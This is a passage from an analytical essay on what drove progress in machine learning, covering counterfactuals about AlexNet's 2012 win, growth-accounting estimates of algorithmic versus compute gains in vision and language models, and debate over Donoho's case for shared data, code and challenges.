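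Counting the arithmetic operations gives a figure in between. Processing one image takes about 1.45 billion operations, based on the sizes of AlexNet's layers, and training on it takes about three times as many. Ninety passes through 1.2 million images then require 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations. If a good desktop computer in 2002 could do 3 billion useful operations a second, it would have needed about 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or five years.

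Sixty computers could therefore have finished a single run in a month in 2002 if the work divided evenly between them, which it rarely does. Getting the design right was the bigger obstacle, because that takes many runs. Nobody was using ReLUs for this in 2002, and Krizhevsky and colleagues say they could not have experimented with such large networks using the traditional units. If the sixfold difference in training time carried over to AlexNet, a run that would take one computer five years with ReLUs would take thirty without them.

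The team had some computing power to spare in 2012. They trained another version on one card, with half as many filters in all but the last convolutional layer. It took slightly longer to train, and its error rate was 1.2 points higher. If the difference was the same on the contest images, its error rate there would have been 19.4%, still almost seven points lower than the runner-up's.

### No public dataset

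Three people in Toronto could not have built ImageNet themselves. It took years and tens of thousands of paid workers, and collecting the pictures depended on the web. Without a public version, they would have had to use a worse dataset, and Russakovsky and colleagues describe two alternatives. Tiny Images had 80 million pictures, but they were only 32 pixels square and nobody had checked the labels. Another collection had detailed labels for more than 600,000 images and video frames but wasn't free.

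Unchecked labels might have been good enough. On ImageNot, a dataset that Salaudeen and Hardt built without checking any labels, later network designs beat AlexNet and ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. But someone would still have had to collect a million full-size pictures in 2010 and persuade others to use them.

Without a public dataset, a large company could still have got this result privately. Google was already training a neural network on 16,000 processor cores in 2012, and it had plenty of images. The lack of a public dataset might have changed who got the result, and how soon others heard about it, more than whether anyone got it. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton give the data more credit, calling the labelled dataset "the essential missing ingredient" in an epilogue to the 2017 reprint of their paper. They are well placed to judge what they needed, but they can't know what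 a company would have done without ImageNet.

Free software, the other part of openness, mattered less for AlexNet itself. The team used Nvidia's programming tools but wrote the neural-network code themselves. Cheap gaming cards did lower the barrier to entry, since a university group could afford them, but this group was not new to the field, as Hinton had worked on neural networks since the 1980s.

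### No public contest

The contest is easier to imagine removing, because the team had results that didn't depend on winning it. The organisers had released the test labels from 2010, so Krizhevsky and colleagues did most of their experiments on that year's images. AlexNet's error rate there was 17.0%, compared with 25.7% for the best published method. They also tested a version of the network on an older release of ImageNet that was not part of the contest and had about 10,000 classes and 8.9 million images. The network's error rate on that release was 40.9%, compared with a previous best of 60.9%.

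The team could have published both results without entering in 2012, and a 20-point improvement is hard to ignore. But the first comparison used a test that existed only because of the 2010 contest. The second had no standard test set, so the team split the images at random and noted that their split differed from the one earlier researchers had used. They thought this made little difference to the results, but a sceptic could have disputed that.

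The contest made the result harder to dispute. The test labels were secret, so nobody could suspect the team of tuning on them. Readers often wonder whether a newcomer who reports beating a rival method ran that method properly, but here experts in the older methods had entered their own best programs on the same images.

### Could a different method have won?

Donoho thinks that if another method had won in 2012, it would have attracted similar investment and so have improved much as neural networks did. As evidence that a rival could have won, he cites work that matched AlexNet with a design he describes as "more mathematically coherent and explainable".

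Zarka, Thiry and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning*, built that design. It first passes the image through a scattering transform, a series of filters that the researchers fix in advance. It then describes each part of the image as a combination of a few patterns from a learned "dictionary", and a classifier uses this description to choose a label. The table compares several versions with the entries from 2012. (The scores for the scattering systems and the later copy of AlexNet come from the public validation images, which tend to give nearly the same error rates as the secret test.)

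| System | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Scattering alone, simple linear classifier | 55.3% |
| Scattering alone, AlexNet's type of classifier | 34.7% |
| Scattering and dictionary, simple linear classifier | 26.3% |
| Runner-up in 2012 | 26.2% |
| Later copy of AlexNet | 20.9% |
| Scattering and dictionary, AlexNet's type of classifier | 19.0% |
| AlexNet, one network, 2012 | 18.2% |

The full scattering system beat the later copy of AlexNet, and it would have beaten every 2012 entry except AlexNet. Its error rate was higher than AlexNet's winning 16.4%, but that score came from averaging several networks, which would probably have helped the scattering system too.

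However, the system depends heavily on what researchers learned in and after 2012. Its classifier copies AlexNet's, with ReLUs and dropout. With a linear classifier, it would have roughly tied with the runner-up. It also uses batch normalisation, a 2015 method for stabilising training, and adapts a 2017 algorithm for finding the right combination of patterns. The most awkward fact for Donoho is that Zarka and colleagues describe their system as a deep convolutional network. They train it on the same photographs as AlexNet, with the same kind of algorithm.

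Other near-matches also use learned neural-network layers. *Scaling the Scattering Transform* (2017) reports that fixed filters followed by a small learned network match AlexNet, with 43.0% error against 43.1% when a program gets one guess per image. Zarka and colleagues also list a 2015 hybrid of hand-designed features and neural-network layers, with an error rate of 21.6%. These results show that AlexNet's particular design wasn't special and that its early layers didn't have to be learned, but not that a method without learned neural-network layers could have won.

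The second half of Donoho's argument, that money would have improved any winner, is harder to check. He points out that contests brought programs for recognising faces, fingerprints and voices up to human level before deep learning, which supports the general idea. But matching AlexNet doesn't show that a method could have reached an error rate of 2.3%. By 2019, when the scattering system caught up with AlexNet, a standard ResNet had an error rate of 5.9%. The comparison isn't quite fair because far fewer people had worked on scattering, and that difference in effort makes Donoho's claim hard to refute.

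### How much the contest decided

Recht gives the contest the most credit for the dominance of neural networks, though he prefaces the claim in *Benchmarking Culture* with "Not to get all monocausal on you". Wilson thinks deep learning needed "striking results on a benchmark the community broadly understood" to win acceptance, which might otherwise have come many years later or never. Donoho agrees that contests drive progress but thinks it mattered little who won this one.

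Recht and Donoho disagree less than they seem to. If the contest could have made almost any method dominant, as Donoho suggests, then neural networks dominate because of the contest. They would disagree only about how much was gained or lost because neural networks won.

Some evidence supports Wilson's account of the resistance. In the reprint's prologue, Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that a leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun's group because it used neural networks and therefore, the reviewers thought, offered no insight into how to design a vision system. The record on MNIST hadn't changed such reviewers' minds, perhaps because handwritten digits seemed too easy. Bao, Lu and Li (2026), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed the careers of more than 5,000 machine-learning researchers and found that those who had been successful before 2012,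 or belonged to established teams, were slower to take up the new topics. After 2012, researchers who stayed close to their earlier work published more papers but had less citation impact.

This is consistent with a field whose leading figures had reasons to resist. It can't show that the contest overcame the resistance, because everyone saw the result at the same time, so there is no comparison group of researchers who didn't see it.

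Wilson's suggestion that the field might still not have accepted deep learning seems too strong. The team's other results and code would have been public, and companies with large private datasets would have had good reason to try deep learning. Losing the contest would more likely have delayed that acceptance by a few years, though this is a guess, as are all the other estimates in this dispute.

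### Bringing AlexNet forward ten years

In *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, Andrej Karpathy asks what could have made AlexNet happen ten years earlier, and finds it hard to name any single thing. He says LeCun would have found its design and training algorithm "extremely recognizable" in 1989. He gives most of the credit to the thousands of engineers who built faster chips, bigger hard drives, image search, Mechanical Turk and CUDA, and describes the Toronto team's work as the "final assembly".

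No single factor seems enough to explain the 2012 result. A contest in 2002 would have had only small image sets. ImageNet without fast GPUs would have left researchers with training runs that took years on a desktop computer. GPUs as fast as those of 2012, without ImageNet, would have let researchers train large networks, but on too few labelled photographs. The full recipe, including ReLUs and dropout, would still have needed both the photographs and the chips.

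Someone who had thought of dropout sooner could perhaps have won in 2010 or 2011. CUDA came out in 2007 and ImageNet in 2009, and the network trained on one graphics card would have been good enough to win. Karpathy may therefore give too little credit to ideas, at least for the last few years before 2012.

The question of why progress sped up around 2012 probably has a different answer from the question of why it took the form of neural networks. More labelled photographs and faster chips determined when a network like AlexNet became practical, but support vector machines could use them too. One team in the 2011 contest trained a support vector machine on a GPU to locate objects. The photographs and chips favoured neural networks only because those networks gained more from them. The contest had little effect on when AlexNet became possible, but it probably had a large effect on how quickly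 other researchers adopted it.

A single case can disprove a claim that something was necessary. AlexNet shows that a team didn't need a company's computing budget or a ready-made neural-network library to get a result this large. It can't show how much of the improvement came from data and how much from chips, because the older methods in the contest differed from AlexNet in too many ways at once. AlexNet is also an unusually favourable case, which people study because it won. An equally large dataset, fast chip or fair contest that led nowhere would be much harder to find in histories of the field.

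## How much of measured progress each input accounts for

Researchers have studied hundreds of models besides AlexNet to separate the contributions of data, processors and new methods, using a technique from economics called growth accounting. In most of their estimates, better methods and more compute account for roughly similar shares of the progress, and data for a smaller share, but the margins of error are very wide. Experiments suggest that much of the gain from better methods depended on growth in compute.

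### What the remainder contains

Economists can explain why a country has grown richer by measuring the growth in its workers and machines, predicting how much more these should produce, and crediting technology with the rest of the increase in output. AI researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress the same way, because they can rarely observe it directly (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

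Suppose this year's best language model performs as well as last year's methods would have with 15 times last year's compute. If its developer used 5 times last year's compute, the extra compute leaves a threefold gain unexplained. Researchers call this remainder algorithmic progress and say that algorithmic efficiency has tripled.

The remainder includes the benefit of better text as well as better algorithms, because researchers count training tokens without measuring their quality. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in training efficiency, while the makers of a newer one claimed a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues quote Beren Millidge's view that "most algorithmic progress is data progress".

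Errors in measuring compute also change the remainder. Most papers don't report training compute, so researchers estimate it from the size of the network or the number of chips. If compute in the example really grew fourfold instead of fivefold, the remainder would be 3.75 instead of 3. Developers also use compute on failed experiments and on larger models that teach smaller ones. This compute usually isn't counted, so its benefits look like better algorithms.

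These accounts don't measure the internet, low barriers to entry or shared tests separately. If a team copies a better training method from public code, the gain is counted in the remainder. A large remainder therefore doesn't show whether sharing contributed a great deal or almost nothing.

### A formula for model size and data

Growth accounting needs a prediction of what the extra inputs should achieve. For language models it usually comes from a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted in 2022, after training more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text:

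L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the floor, as in the learning curve for data alone. The other two terms are the extra loss from having too small a model and too little text.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, corrected the fit to

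L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes C ≈ 6ND operations, so a developer with 100 times the compute can make the model 100 times larger, or make both the model and the text 10 times larger. The table applies the corrected formula to both choices.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss |
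|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.53 |
| Larger model, same text | 100 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 2.24 |
| Larger model, more text | 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 2.13 |

At the starting point, the two removable terms each add about 0.36 to the loss. Making only the model larger cuts one term to 0.07 and leaves the other unchanged, which gives a loss of 2.24. A developer who increased both model size and the amount of text could reach the same loss with only about 18 times the original compute. Even an infinitely large model trained on the original amount of text would have a loss of 2.17, which is worse than the balanced choice.

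Dividing compute better between model size and training data can cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of more than five. Growth accounting treats that saving as algorithmic progress, although it requires no new network architecture. Something like this happened in practice, because Kaplan and colleagues (2020) had recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger models.

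Hoffmann and colleagues' published formula implied a best ratio of about 70 training tokens per parameter, yet they trained their own model, Chinchilla, with 20. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered data on 240 of the training runs from the colours of the dots in a published chart and found that the formula didn't fit them. The original team's fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the results had made the fit worse. The corrected formula gives a best ratio of about 20.

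The law's constants are still uncertain; the standard error of B, for example, is 1,293. Its form may not be the best either, since *Skaling* (2026) proposes another formula with lower prediction errors in most of its comparisons. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) suggests that contradictory results in this literature persist partly because researchers often don't release their models and code. Any error in the prediction becomes an error in the remainder.

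### Why the order matters

Credit for progress is harder to divide when inputs multiply. Suppose a measure of performance equals algorithmic efficiency times compute. If efficiency rises from 1 to 3 and compute from 1 to 5, performance rises from 1 to 15, a gain of 14.

The share of the same progress credited to algorithms depends on which input comes first in the calculation. If compute comes first, it raises performance from 1 to 5, and better algorithms then raise it from 5 to 15. Algorithms get credit for 10 of the 14 points, or 71%. If algorithms come first, they raise performance only from 1 to 3, which is 2 of the 14 points, or 14%.

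One solution is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added. Algorithms contribute 10 points in one order and 2 in the other, so their average is 6 points, or 43% of the total, and compute accounts for the other 57%. With three inputs there are six orders to average.

Another solution is to use logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Since ln 3 + ln 5 = ln 15, algorithms' share is ln 3/ln 15, or 41%, whichever input is counted first. This method works only when the inputs' effects multiply. It also makes large differences look modest, because two successive tenfold gains count as equal steps.

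With no growth in compute, performance would have reached only 3, losing 86% of the gain. With no better algorithms, it would have reached 5, losing 71%. These losses add up to more than 100%, so an input's share of progress does not measure how much would have been lost without it. A 43% share, for example, does not mean that 57% of the progress would have happened anyway.

### Image recognition

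In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) applied Shapley values to 124 image models tested on ImageNet. They fitted a formula that predicts accuracy from a model's compute, number of training images and year. The year stands in for algorithmic progress, since later models tend to do better with the same inputs.

Algorithms account for an estimated 65% of the improvement between AlexNet and ResNet-50, a network from 2015, and compute accounts for 35%. Data accounts for none of it because the training set hadn't grown. Between AlexNet and ViT-e, a much larger and more recent network, the estimated shares are 42% for algorithms, 44% for compute and 15% for data. Across all the comparisons, algorithms' share ranges from 25% to 71% and tends to be smaller for recent models.

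Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that algorithms and hardware contributed roughly equally. "Hardware" is misleading here, because they measured the number of operations, which companies increased mostly by spending more. If compute accounts for 44% of progress, and falling prices account for about 30% of the growth in compute, as investment figures suggest, then falling prices would account for only about 13% of progress.

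They also estimate that algorithmic progress halved the compute needed for a given accuracy every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. An earlier study by Hernandez and Brown got 16 months by training later networks only until they matched AlexNet's accuracy. By 2019, this took 44 times less compute than training AlexNet had.

The estimated halving time depends heavily on the accuracy target. In Erdil and Besiroglu's calculations, it falls from 7.7 months for 60% accuracy to less than one month for 88%. Old methods would need enormous amounts of compute to reach a high target, if they could reach it at all, so new methods look more important as the target rises.

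### Language models

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) adapted Hoffmann's formula to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They replaced N and D with "effective" amounts that grow by a fixed percentage each year, as if better methods made each parameter and token more effective. After comparing about 90 versions of the formula, they estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with an interval of 5 to 14 months.

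Over ten years, the gain from algorithms is about 380-fold if the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every 14 months, and about 17 million-fold if it halves every five months. The central estimate is roughly 20,000-fold. Training compute grew about ten million-fold over the same period, so on a logarithmic scale algorithms account for nearly 40% of the growth in effective compute and physical compute accounts for just over 60%.

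Researchers usually don't train models using old methods and large amounts of compute, so few models can help separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. Parker Whitfill, whom Gundlach and colleagues cite, argues that correcting for this might reduce the estimated algorithmic progress by about a factor of ten. The 2024 study's formula also assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large models. Versions without this assumption fitted the data almost as well, so the historical data can't show whether it is correct.

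The 2024 study measured only how well models predict text, and missed later gains from methods such as training models to reason before they answer. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tried to include these gains by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their formula gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and a stronger model should score more. Most models had been tested on several benchmarks, so the researchers could compare models that had no benchmark in common.

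They then estimated how much extra compute improves ability, using three families of Meta's Llama models because models within a family share the same method and data but differ in compute. By comparing this with the progress of leading models, they estimated that the compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year. But the estimate was fourfold using one Llama family and twentyfold using another, and the full range is 1-fold to 50-fold.

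| Study | What it covers | Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image models, 2012–2022 | 2.5× | 1.4–8× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 1.8–5.3× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Language models on 38 benchmarks | 6× | 1–50× |

The higher figure in the last row may reflect faster progress, the broader measure, or just the uncertainty about Llama. The studies' ranges overlap so much that their results are broadly consistent.

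### Looking for the gains in experiments

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain they take from the 2024 study. Neil Thompson worked on both projects. They started with ablations on a small Transformer, measuring how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss after each change. The Transformer is a 2017 network design that compares all the tokens in a passage with one another, and nearly all current language models are based on it.

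Most changes made little difference. Better normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a workable range, and a better optimiser each saved less than half the compute. Different schedules for changing the learning rate made almost no difference. Together, the improvements cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. Multiplying their separate effects would have given a factor of 21.7, so combining the gains that individual papers report can greatly exaggerate progress.

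The total was still less than 100-fold after including other papers' estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and networks that use only some of their parameters at a time. That left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

Gundlach and colleagues then asked whether some methods save more compute in larger models. They trained LSTMs and Transformers with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters and fitted a curve to each design's best results. As compute (C) increased, the reducible part of the loss fell as C^(−0.067) for the LSTM and C^(−0.093) for the Transformer.

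This small difference in exponents has a large effect over a wide range of compute. To match a Transformer with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), so the Transformer's advantage grows as C^(0.39), or about 2.4 times for every tenfold increase in compute. But a Transformer without four of the main improvements made after 2017 had nearly the same exponent as a modern one, so those improvements save about the same proportion of compute at every size.

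Extending the curves to the compute of a leading model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, gives a 3,360-fold gain in compute efficiency over the LSTM. The switch to Transformers contributes a factor of 352, and the move from Kaplan's split of the compute budget to Chinchilla's contributes 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the extrapolated gain. Everything else contributes the remaining factor of about 2.6, which is still a useful saving in compute.

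This result means that the remainder in growth accounting could show steady algorithmic progress long after the invention responsible for it. If nobody had invented anything after 2017 and developers had only trained larger Transformers each year, their algorithmic efficiency relative to an LSTM would still have risen, by more than 60% a year at recent rates of compute growth, but it wouldn't have risen at all relative to a 2017 Transformer.

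#### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The largest training runs used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, estimated with C ≈ 6ND, so the result depends on the curves holding for models with tens of thousands of times more compute. Gundlach and colleagues tested how the total gain changes if the gap between the two exponents is 25% larger or smaller. The gain ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold when the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP are held fixed, and from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold under a cruder version of the test. The two main changes still account for most of the total in both versions.

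Better tuning might also narrow the gap between Transformers and large LSTMs, because researchers have spent years learning how to enlarge Transformers and much less time on large LSTMs. Similarly, people long thought that a simple optimizer called SGD was much worse than Adam for training Transformers, until a 2025 study found only a small difference with the right settings.

The extrapolated total is also smaller than 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Better data could explain some of the gap, but Gundlach and colleagues didn't test the effect of data. Their experiments are good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute, but much weaker evidence for the exact figure of 88%.

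### Did growing compute shape the inventions?

Cunningham and colleagues write that Gundlach's group "show conclusively" that algorithmic progress has favoured large models, which seems too strong for such a long extrapolation. They also offer another reading of the result, in which researchers developed methods that work best at large scale because compute was growing. If compute hadn't grown, researchers would have had little reason to look for such methods and no way to test them. They might have found better ways to train small models instead.

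They illustrate the problem with a formula in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If both are 10, capability is 100. Raising only A to 30 leaves capability at 100, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. If T also rises to 30, capability jumps to 900. A historian who saw only the jump would have trouble saying whether the algorithms or the compute caused it. A formula fitted to this history would also be a poor guide to what researchers would do if T stopped growing, since they could then work on a different kind of algorithm.

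The race to train a small language model gives this reading some support. Contestants cut training time 35-fold on fixed hardware, far more than the ablations would suggest at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues also report that the training time needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold since 2019, and they attribute this to algorithms. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the switch from LSTMs can't have contributed to this fall.

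Both examples are imperfect evidence. Contestants tuned the small model for a single target and borrowed many of their ideas from a field whose compute was growing. GPT-2's original training may also have been inefficient, which would make it easy to beat.

### Old programs on new machines

In some fields, researchers can separate the effect of better programs from that of better hardware by running an old program on a new machine and a new program on an old machine, then seeing which combination does better. This way, they don't have to guess how the old program would have done with more computing power.

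Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), as described by Ho and colleagues (2024), compared the effects of better software and better hardware on SAT solvers, programs that check whether a list of logical conditions can all be true at once. Solvers from 2019 on hardware from 1999 solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s on hardware from 2019, so twenty years of software improvements helped about as much as twenty years of hardware improvements.

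Koch and colleagues (2022) made a similar comparison for linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of limits, such as the cheapest way to supply a chain of shops. Since 2001, machines had become about 20 times faster and the software about 9 times faster. For harder problems, in which some quantities must be whole numbers, the software had become 50 times faster. On a logarithmic scale, software accounted for 42% of the total speed-up for the simpler problems and 57% for the harder ones.

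These ratios leave out problems that the old program never finishes, because nobody can calculate a speedup for them, yet the gain on these problems may be the biggest. In a recent set of test problems, 62% had once taken more than a day and now took 104 seconds on average.

For chess, Adamczewski (2022), whom Erdil and Besiroglu cite, found hardware about twice as important as software. By that estimate, software accounts for about a third of the progress, well above the 12% of the variation in playing strength that Thompson, Ge and Manso attributed to everything other than compute. Adamczewski's estimate is probably the better guide, because it comes from changing hardware and software separately.

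Swapping is less reliable when people design programs for the machines they expect to use, a worry Paul Christiano has raised about chess. In Andrej Karpathy's experiments with a handwriting network from 1989, modern training methods cut the error rate by 60% without making the network any larger. But a miniature Transformer that used the same small amount of compute performed badly, so one of the field's most important inventions would have looked like a mistake with the compute available in 1989.

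The well-studied fields may also be unusual, because people are more likely to run these comparisons where they already know that programs have got better. Sherry and Thompson (2021) examined more than 100 families of algorithms and found that around half had improved little or not at all.

### If compute growth slows

Forecasters want to know how much progress would continue if chips, electricity or money became scarce. That depends on whether algorithms would keep improving without growth in compute, and forecasters can't infer this from each input's share of past progress.

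The table is again based on compute growing fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. With growth measured on a logarithmic scale, it shows how fast effective compute would grow relative to its old pace if compute growth halved (to about 2.2-fold a year) or stopped.

| Share of algorithmic progress that depends on compute growth | Pace if compute growth halves | Pace if compute growth stops |
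|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 41% |
| 63% | 58% | 15% |
| All | 50% | 0% |

The middle row is a rough reading of Gundlach and colleagues' results. They think the gain over an LSTM could be only about 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP, compared with 3,360-fold at the 2023 level. On a logarithmic scale, 37% of the gain was therefore available without the growth in compute, and the other 63% required it. Using 88% here would be wrong because Transformers already beat LSTMs at small sizes.

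If compute stopped growing, the pace could still be higher than 15%. A developer whose compute stayed at today's level would immediately get the full benefit of a new method at that level, even if the benefit depended heavily on size. But the benefits of old methods would no longer grow automatically. New methods might also become harder to find, as Gundlach and colleagues point out, because a method that works only in very large models may look useless in a small trial.

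The first row is closer to the assumption in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Leading models have gained about 0.55 points a year on the paper's scale, and it estimates that algorithms alone would add about 0.3 points a year with compute held fixed. That would be a little over half the previous pace, but the estimate's range of 0.1 to 0.5 includes both a severe slowdown and almost none.

AI systems that do research might make up for some of the lost compute. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress could keep accelerating without more compute or staff if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score, made research at least 15% more productive. After the index had risen 16 points, engineers at Anthropic reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. That works out at 9% a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure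 is very likely too high. But they expect the gain per point to keep rising, so it could reach 15% later.

Experiments need chips too, so a shortage could slow research even if good ideas were plentiful. Cunningham and colleagues say that attempts to measure how well extra researchers can replace experimental compute have been inconclusive. They suggest that companies randomly vary how much labour and compute each research team gets or, more cheaply, ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice as much of either.

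## Whether the factors work only together

Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the most valuable new methods help mainly when developers also have more compute. Donoho makes the stronger claim that a field speeds up when its researchers share data, share runnable code and compete on scored challenges, and that any two of these practices help much less than all three. But fields with only two have made good progress, and AI has kept improving since its leading laboratories stopped publishing much of their work. The practices may well strengthen one another, but they are unlikely to work only together.

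### The case for three practices at once

Donoho uses "data sharing" to mean public datasets that anyone can load with a line of code. Code sharing means giving other researchers everything they need to rerun an entire experiment, not just the main program. A challenge has a public dataset, a numerical score, a group of competitors and a leaderboard. He says researchers worked towards these three practices for decades, and that the practices became nearly effortless in the 2010s, after companies had built cloud computing to serve smartphones.

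Machine learning adopted the three practices more fully than any other field and progressed unusually fast. Donoho concludes that the practices explain the speed. He thinks that without them, far fewer people could have contributed, and researchers would have been less enthusiastic because they doubted one another's results.

Two of his three practices, sharing data and sharing code, depend on the internet. The third is shared evaluation. Together, the three lower the barriers to entry, because a newcomer can start from someone else's working experiment. He also gives examples of what goes wrong when one of them is missing.

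| Practices in place | What researchers lack | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and code | A defined task | Exploring a dataset with no set question |
| Data and challenges | Other people's code to build on | The Netflix Prize; US military contests in recognising faces and fingerprints |
| Code and challenges | A common dataset | Clinical research with private patient records |

Donoho says that a field in any of these positions can't achieve frictionless reproducibility. This is true by definition, because he uses the term to mean having all three practices. His claim that progress is "notably slower" with only two is worth testing, but he doesn't measure how fast any of these fields advanced.

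One of his examples counts against him. He lists some of the military contests as lacking a practice because they let competitors keep their code secret. Yet he also credits such contests with bringing programs for recognising faces, fingerprints and voices up to human level. He could reply that this took decades and would have gone faster with shared code, but that would mean progress is slower without one of the practices, not that it is impossible.

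Donoho treats computing power as a background condition, available to anyone who can pay. He estimates that the world's computing capacity is perhaps 10,000 times what it was when smartphones arrived, and that better ways of organising computation gave researchers another factor of 1,000. If every field could rent the same machines, computing power alone can't explain why machine learning advanced faster than other fields.

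But fields differ in how much they can do with more computing power. A neural network usually improves when its developers can use ten times as much, while doctors running a clinical trial still have to wait to see how their patients fare. Machine learning may have progressed faster than other fields because it could make the best use of computing power that everyone could buy. Donoho accepts that scaling up worked for ten years, though he calls it a bet that paid off through luck.

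### What would show that the practices need each other

Suppose a field with none of the three practices advances at speed 1, and a field with all three advances at speed 8. The table shows three ways the practices could raise the speed from 1 to 8.

| Practices in place | Speed if each adds the same amount | Speed if each doubles it | Speed if they work only together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
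| One | 3.3 | 2 | 1 |
| Two | 5.7 | 4 | 1 |
| Three | 8 | 8 | 8 |

If each practice doubles the speed, the practices are complements, because each adds 4 to the speed when the other two are in place but only 1 when neither is. Fields with one or two of the practices are needed to tell which column is closest to the truth, because comparing machine learning with a field that has none would give the same result in all three columns.

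The experiments on contests have a similar limitation. Boudreau and Lakhani varied code sharing, and Lemus and Marshall varied leaderboards, but in each experiment all the contestants had the same data and scoring rule. Neither experiment could show what code sharing or leaderboards would have added without shared data and a shared scoring rule.

An organiser could test this by randomly assigning contests to four sets of rules. Competitors would see one another's code, a leaderboard, both or neither. If *S* is the average best score under each set of rules, code and leaderboards are complements when

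*S*(both) − *S*(leaderboard only) > *S*(code only) − *S*(neither).

If the factors depend on each other, sharing code should help more when competitors can also see the rankings. A contest organiser could test this, but would need to run many contests under each set of rules, because competitors who build on one another's code don't produce independent results. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment.

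### Replies to the argument

*19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity* (2024), a post on Gelman's blog, lists the 16 replies that the journal printed to Donoho's article. Lorena Barba's reply is titled "The Path to Frictionless Reproducibility Is Still Under Construction", and Juliana Freire asks in her title whether the singularity can "scale beyond machine learning". Recht, who also wrote a reply, largely agrees with Donoho and compares the practices to distributed optimisation, in which many computers work on one problem and pool their results.

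Gelman agrees that the practices matter but says that "every reduction of friction helps a bit". For a project on survey data, he and his colleagues began with code on their laptops. They planned next to write code that other people could try to break, and perhaps later a general package. He expects each stage to make the idea useful sooner or to show sooner that it is a dead end. This sounds more like a series of separate gains than a threshold, although it is only one statistician's experience.

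Gelman also objects to the article's remark that only projects with all three practices are "truly empirical science", because hardly any research before the last few decades would qualify. He adds that researchers can be completely open and still do bad science. In machine learning, a professor may supervise many students who each need several conference papers a year, all presented as breakthroughs. Gelman thinks this pushes people to tune a method to one problem and leave out the details.

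A data scientist in industry made a sharper complaint in response to an earlier post on the same blog, *Frictionless reproducibility; methods as proto-algorithms* (2023). He wrote that colleagues choose methods by how easy they are to run. His main example was Prophet, a free forecasting program that he said is hugely popular despite doing terribly in every accuracy comparison. Donoho agreed and added that reproducible code brings steady improvement only where there is a defined task and a score.

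Prophet doesn't fit that reply well, because forecasters had the accuracy comparisons and, according to the data scientist, kept using the program anyway. The field seems to have lacked people who cared about the scores. Donoho does say that the three practices also need an engaged community of researchers. That is reasonable, but it makes his argument harder to refute, because if a field had all three practices and still moved slowly, he could say that its researchers weren't engaged enough.

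Ease of use can also be mistaken for progress. Donoho gives Seurat, a program for analysing gene activity in single cells, as an example of how quickly ideas now spread. Within a few meetings, a biologist he worked with went from doubting it to insisting that nobody would take results seriously without it. Donoho studied some of the competing programs and decided that Seurat had won mainly because it was easy to adopt and drew attractive charts. The example shows that a method can take over a field quickly, but not that biologists learned more as a result.

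*Data Science* (2025) calls Donoho's view of how the field would have developed without deep learning a "counterfactual conjecture". It also warns that computational research may drift away from theory as results arrive faster, and proposes measuring how many new results are useful and how many are redundant or incremental. Without such a measure, a field that publishes small improvements every day seems to progress faster than one that makes a large discovery every few years.

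### Progress in fields with different practices

#### Protein structures

A protein is a long chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, and biologists want to predict that shape from the order of the molecules. Since 1994, researchers have tested their predictions in CASP, a contest held about every two years. According to Donoho, CASP has followed all three practices rigorously, "gradually improving" predictions over three decades.

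A field with all three practices should have advanced quickly, but protein structure prediction advanced gradually until Google's DeepMind entered the CASP contest with AlphaFold, a neural network, in 2018 and then with a much better version in 2020. Donoho attributes DeepMind's win to "overwhelming computational resources". If he is right, the field had all three practices for more than twenty years but lacked enough computing power, a factor he treats as background.

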